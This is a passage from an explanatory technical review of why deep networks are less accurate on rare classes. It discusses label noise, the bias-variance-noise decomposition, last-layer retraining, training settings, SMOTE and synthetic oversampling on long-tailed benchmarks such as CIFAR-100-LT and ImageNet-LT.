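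Networks can easily confuse similar classes, such as shirts and T-shirts, but in Ma and colleagues' comparison, the distance between class means was a weak predictor of class accuracy on its own, with an absolute correlation of about 0.2 on balanced CIFAR-10. *Predicting and Enhancing the Fairness of DNNs* (2023) tracked class separation during training on balanced datasets, including Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training reduced the influence of separation on class accuracy, but the curvature of a class, or how sharply the surface containing its features bends, still had a strong negative correlation with accuracy at the end.

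### Noisy labels and noisy measurements

Label noise is the share of examples whose label is wrong. It is harder to compare with class error than the other predictors are, because we usually cannot tell a wrong label from an unusual example. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that researchers often cannot estimate irreducible noise directly, because that requires the best possible classifier.

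The same rate of labelling mistakes also does more damage to a rare class. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 photographs of cats and 50 of lynxes, and annotators mislabel 1% of each as the other. About 50 cat photographs are then labelled "lynx", so about half the photographs with that label show cats, while almost all of those labelled "cat" are labelled correctly. A comparison across classes of different sizes would therefore mix the effects of noise and rarity.

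Errors in the inputs can interact with group size in a similar way. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) studies linear models that predict a number from a noisy measurement. The noise flattens the fitted line, which pulls every prediction towards the overall mean. Suppose the true values are equally spread out within two groups, but average 0 in the group with 90% of the data and 1 in the other group. The overall mean is 0.1, so the average prediction error is nine times as large in the small group. If the groups were the same size, the average errors would be equally large. A better measurement would remove this gap, but more data would not.

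### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide the difference in error between two groups into three parts. For an input x, let y* be the best possible prediction and y_m the main prediction, which for the 0-1 error is the answer that the classifier gives most often when trained on different random samples. Then

- bias B is the loss of y_m measured against y*, which is 0 if they agree and 1 if they don't
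- variance V is the probability that a newly trained classifier disagrees with y_m
- noise N is the probability that the actual label differs from y*.

With two classes, if the main prediction is the best one, the probability of an error at x is

V + N − 2VN

The last term appears because a wrong prediction sometimes matches an unexpected label. Suppose a common group and a rare group both have 10% noise and no bias. If variance is 5% in the common group and 30% in the rare one, the errors are 14% and 34%. If the main prediction is wrong, 1 − V replaces V in the formula, and higher variance then lowers the error.

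Each part has a different remedy. A difference in bias indicates that the model is not flexible enough to fit both groups, like the linear classifier on the three clusters described earlier. A difference in variance can come from having fewer examples of one group, and more examples would reduce it. But Chen, Johansson and Sontag note that it can also arise because one group's inputs vary more, so high variance does not prove that rarity caused it. Researchers can estimate variance by retraining on random subsets of the data. Bias and noise are harder to estimate because they usually depend on the best possible classifier, which is unknown.

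A difference in noise remains even for the best classifier. Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that when groups differ in noise, no model can equalize their errors without extra information about the inputs or an increase in bias or variance. Noise here includes error from class overlap as well as from wrong labels. In the earlier example of two overlapping classes with priors of 0.9 and 0.1, the best classifier gets 54% of the minority class wrong, and all of that error counts as noise when comparing the classes. With equal priors, the figure would be 16%. Rarity can therefore raise variance, because there are fewer examples, and noise, because the class prior is lower. Logit adjustment equalizes the errors in that example by moving away from the predictions with the lowest average error, which increases bias.

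### Changing the number of examples

The earlier experiments removed training images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without changing the difficulty of the classes, so they are the most direct evidence that rarity slows learning and lowers accuracy.

However, removing images reduces both the number of examples and the class prior, so it doesn't identify the mechanism. One can isolate the prior by keeping the rare class's images and adding images of other classes. When Fang and colleagues did this, accuracy on the minority classes fell. Shrinking every class by the same factor isolates the number of examples, because it leaves the priors unchanged.

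Pukowski and Lu (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance*, varied the number of easy and hard examples within classes. As a network trains, the features of a class usually draw together and later spread out again. Pukowski and Lu call an example hard if the network misclassifies it when this spreading begins. On MNIST, easy examples outnumber hard ones by 13 to 1, so the hard ones are also rare.

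Adding 3,250 easy training examples raised accuracy on easy test images from 47% to 80%, but adding 5,000 hard ones raised accuracy on hard test images only from 17% to 24%. A shortage of examples therefore does not explain most of the errors on hard images, at least for the simple networks in this experiment. Some hard examples may have wrong labels, which more similar data would not correct. Hard images are also defined as ones that networks get wrong, so low accuracy on them partly follows from the definition, but the small gain from 5,000 more examples is still useful evidence.

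Networks trained only on hard MNIST examples correctly classified about 50% of easy test images, while those trained only on easy examples correctly classified about 15% of hard ones.

### Misleading cues look more reliable in small samples

Rarity can also create misleading cues that would be easier to detect in a larger sample. Suppose 80% of speedboat photographs show open sea, and the photographs are independent. The chance that all the training images show open sea is 0.8⁵, or 33%, with five images, but about 0.001% with 50. With 20 independent cues, each as common as open sea, an average of six or seven would appear in all five images, and a network could use any of them to fit the training data.

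Wan and colleagues looked for this effect with class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's score for a class. They trained one network on the balanced CIFAR-100 and another on CIFAR-100-LT, then compared the two networks' maps for the same images. The maps were similar for common classes but differed much more for rare ones. The balanced network learned the same rare classes from more images, so difficulty alone cannot explain the difference.

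The maps don't prove that the long-tailed network relies on backgrounds, though. A network that has learned a class poorly for any reason may use different parts of an image, and Wan and colleagues use similarity to the balanced network only as an indirect measure. The experiment is evidence that rarity affects which features a network uses, but it doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy comes from misleading cues. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the designers put the cue in the data, so the cue would persist in a larger sample with the same proportions.

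### Retraining only the last layer

A network may compute features that distinguish a rare class even if its last layer makes poor use of them. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, tested this by training the whole network on the long-tailed data, then freezing every layer except the last and retraining that layer on batches that contained every class equally often. An alternative that takes less compute rescales the last layer's weight vector for each class, without retraining.

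Kang and colleagues found that ordinary sampling, in which every image is equally likely to appear, produced the best features, and that drawing equally from every class throughout training produced worse ones. *Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification* (2021) describes two studies in which rebalancing from the start harmed the features, while ordinary sampling harmed the last layer's accuracy on rare classes. This explains why the second stage can help even though equal sampling from the start often doesn't.

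In July 2026, Terven and colleagues measured how retraining the last layer affects networks first trained with cross-entropy or with Balanced Softmax. On ImageNet-LT, retraining after Balanced Softmax changed about two million weights and took 7% to 9% as long as the initial training.

| Dataset | Training loss | Few, before | Few, after | Many, before | Many, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | Cross-entropy | 9.9% | 14.8% | 65.9% | 64.7% |
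| CIFAR-100-LT | Balanced Softmax | 19.9% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 57.2% |
| ImageNet-LT | Cross-entropy | 22.4% | 32.5% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| ImageNet-LT | Balanced Softmax | 38.2% | 45.1% | 63.6% | 54.5% |
| Places-LT | Cross-entropy | 6.6% | 13.7% | 39.2% | 39.0% |
| Places-LT | Balanced Softmax | 18.6% | 28.4% | 36.8% | 26.2% |

Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the Few classes by 5 to 10 points in every row. After cross-entropy training, accuracy on the Many classes fell by less than 4 points. The frozen features therefore contained useful information about rare classes that the original last layer had not used.

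The results after Balanced Softmax are harder to interpret. Overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT fell from 51.0% to 49.4%, and on Places-LT the Few classes ended up more accurate than the Many classes. One likely reason is that the method corrects for the class priors twice. Its second stage samples every class equally, which removes the priors, but keeps the Balanced Softmax offset, which removes them again. Terven and colleagues did not test the second stage without the offset, so part of the gain on Few classes may come from favouring them too much.

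Even then, a 32-point gap remains on CIFAR-100-LT. The frozen features may not distinguish the rare classes well enough, or 5 to 20 images may be too few to retrain the last layer accurately. Retraining the last layer on hundreds of new images of each rare class, with the features still frozen, would help separate these explanations.

### Tuning ordinary training settings

Some of the gap that researchers attribute to imbalance comes from training settings chosen for balanced data. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that batch size hardly mattered on balanced data but that small batches were clearly better on highly imbalanced data, even though many contained no rare examples. Data augmentation, such as cropping or recolouring training images, helped rare classes much more than common ones. Accuracy kept rising with network size on balanced data but peaked at about 20 million weights on imbalanced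 data. Across a dozen architectures, the correlation between accuracy on balanced and imbalanced versions of CIFAR-100 was only 0.14.

They then compared plain cross-entropy with specialized methods, giving all of them the same improved settings. The table shows overall accuracy at an imbalance ratio of 100.

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 84.9% | 47.7% |
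| Weighting the loss by class | 81.8% | 42.1% |
| Resampling the classes | 82.1% | 42.8% |
| LDAM with delayed re-weighting | 84.9% | 47.2% |
| MiSLAS, a two-stage method | 85.1% | 47.3% |

Plain training did about as well as the best of these methods and better than simple weighting or resampling. It also did much better than the 37.3% that Terven and colleagues measured for cross-entropy on CIFAR-100-LT. Settings do not explain that whole difference, because their network was also much smaller.

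Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues confirmed that plain training eventually fitted all the training examples, including the rare ones. The differences between methods therefore come from generalization rather than slow learning. Methods that packed the training features of rare classes more tightly around the class means also had lower test accuracy. The best-performing additions counter overfitting, for example by using stronger label smoothing for rare classes. Label smoothing replaces a target probability of 1 with a slightly lower value and shares the remainder among all the classes.

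Better settings do not make a network as accurate on rare classes as on common ones. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, the tuned network with plain cross-entropy was 70.5% accurate on the Many classes and 20.1% accurate on the Few classes. The improvements may also depend on the dataset. Methods' performance on CIFAR-10-LT correlated only weakly (0.03 to 0.19) with their performance on eye scans, satellite images and photographs of skin lesions.

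### What copies and synthetic examples add

Copying a rare image makes it count more in the loss but adds no new information about its class. Under the improved settings, resampling the classes lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points, and the rare classes' training features became more tightly packed. Copying can still help when a network has underfitted the rare classes, as in Fang and colleagues' experiments with Minority Collapse.

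SMOTE creates new points between a rare example and one of its k nearest neighbours in the same class. Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling*, bound how far the average loss on such points can be from the true loss on the minority class. Apart from constants, logarithms and terms that shrink as one adds synthetic points, the bound is

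n₁^(−1/2) + (k/n₁)^(1/d)

where n₁ is the number of real minority examples and d is the number of input coordinates. Adding synthetic points cannot reduce this part. With k = 5 and two coordinates, raising n₁ from 100 to 10,000 reduces the second term from 0.22 to 0.022. With ten coordinates it falls only from 0.74 to 0.47, because the neighbours are far apart.

The theorem also requires every ball centered on a possible minority input to contain at least a minimum share of the minority's probability, which depends on the ball's radius. This rules out sparse tails. The loss must change smoothly with the input, and the set of possible classifiers must not be too complex. Even then, the result is an upper bound on the error, so it does not show that SMOTE does better than weighting the real examples.

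Synthetic images can add more if they borrow variety from common classes. Zhu and colleagues report that ConCutMix's composite images raised the accuracy of a network trained from scratch on the Few classes of ImageNet-LT from 16.3% with cross-entropy to 31.0%. Accuracy on the Many classes barely changed, from 69.7% to 69.2%, so a simple trade-off between common and rare classes does not explain the gain. Less overfitting, less reliance on typical backgrounds, or both could explain it, and this comparison does not separate them.

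Badly placed synthetic examples can lower accuracy on rare classes. Terven and colleagues created artificial feature vectors near the boundary between each training example and the class that the network was most likely to confuse it with. For a rare example, that class is often a common one, so many of the artificial vectors lay close to common classes and pulled the rare class's vector in the wrong direction. Accuracy on the Few classes of CIFAR-100-LT fell from 25.1% to 20.7%. In a single run that used a randomly chosen class instead of the most confusable one, it was 26.1%.

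### When discarding common examples helps

Discarding common examples removes information, so it should help only if those examples also do harm. They can do so by reinforcing a misleading cue, as in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with large models.

Common examples can also move the boundary too far for a balanced test set. In an experiment with 200 minority examples from CIFAR-100, adding majority examples first lowered the error on balanced test data, probably by improving the shared features, and then raised it. The added examples did not make the minority class harder, so difficulty cannot explain the later rise. But the experiment does not show whether the cause was the changed prior or worse features. If only the prior had changed, correcting the logits would fix the problem without discarding majority examples.

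Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues caution against the common belief that training data should be more balanced than test data, especially for large datasets.

Balancing classes by discarding images removes more data the smaller the rarest class is. Cutting every class in CIFAR-100-LT to five images would discard about 95% of the training set. Researchers can avoid losing most of that data by learning the features from all the images and using a balanced sample only to retrain the last layer.
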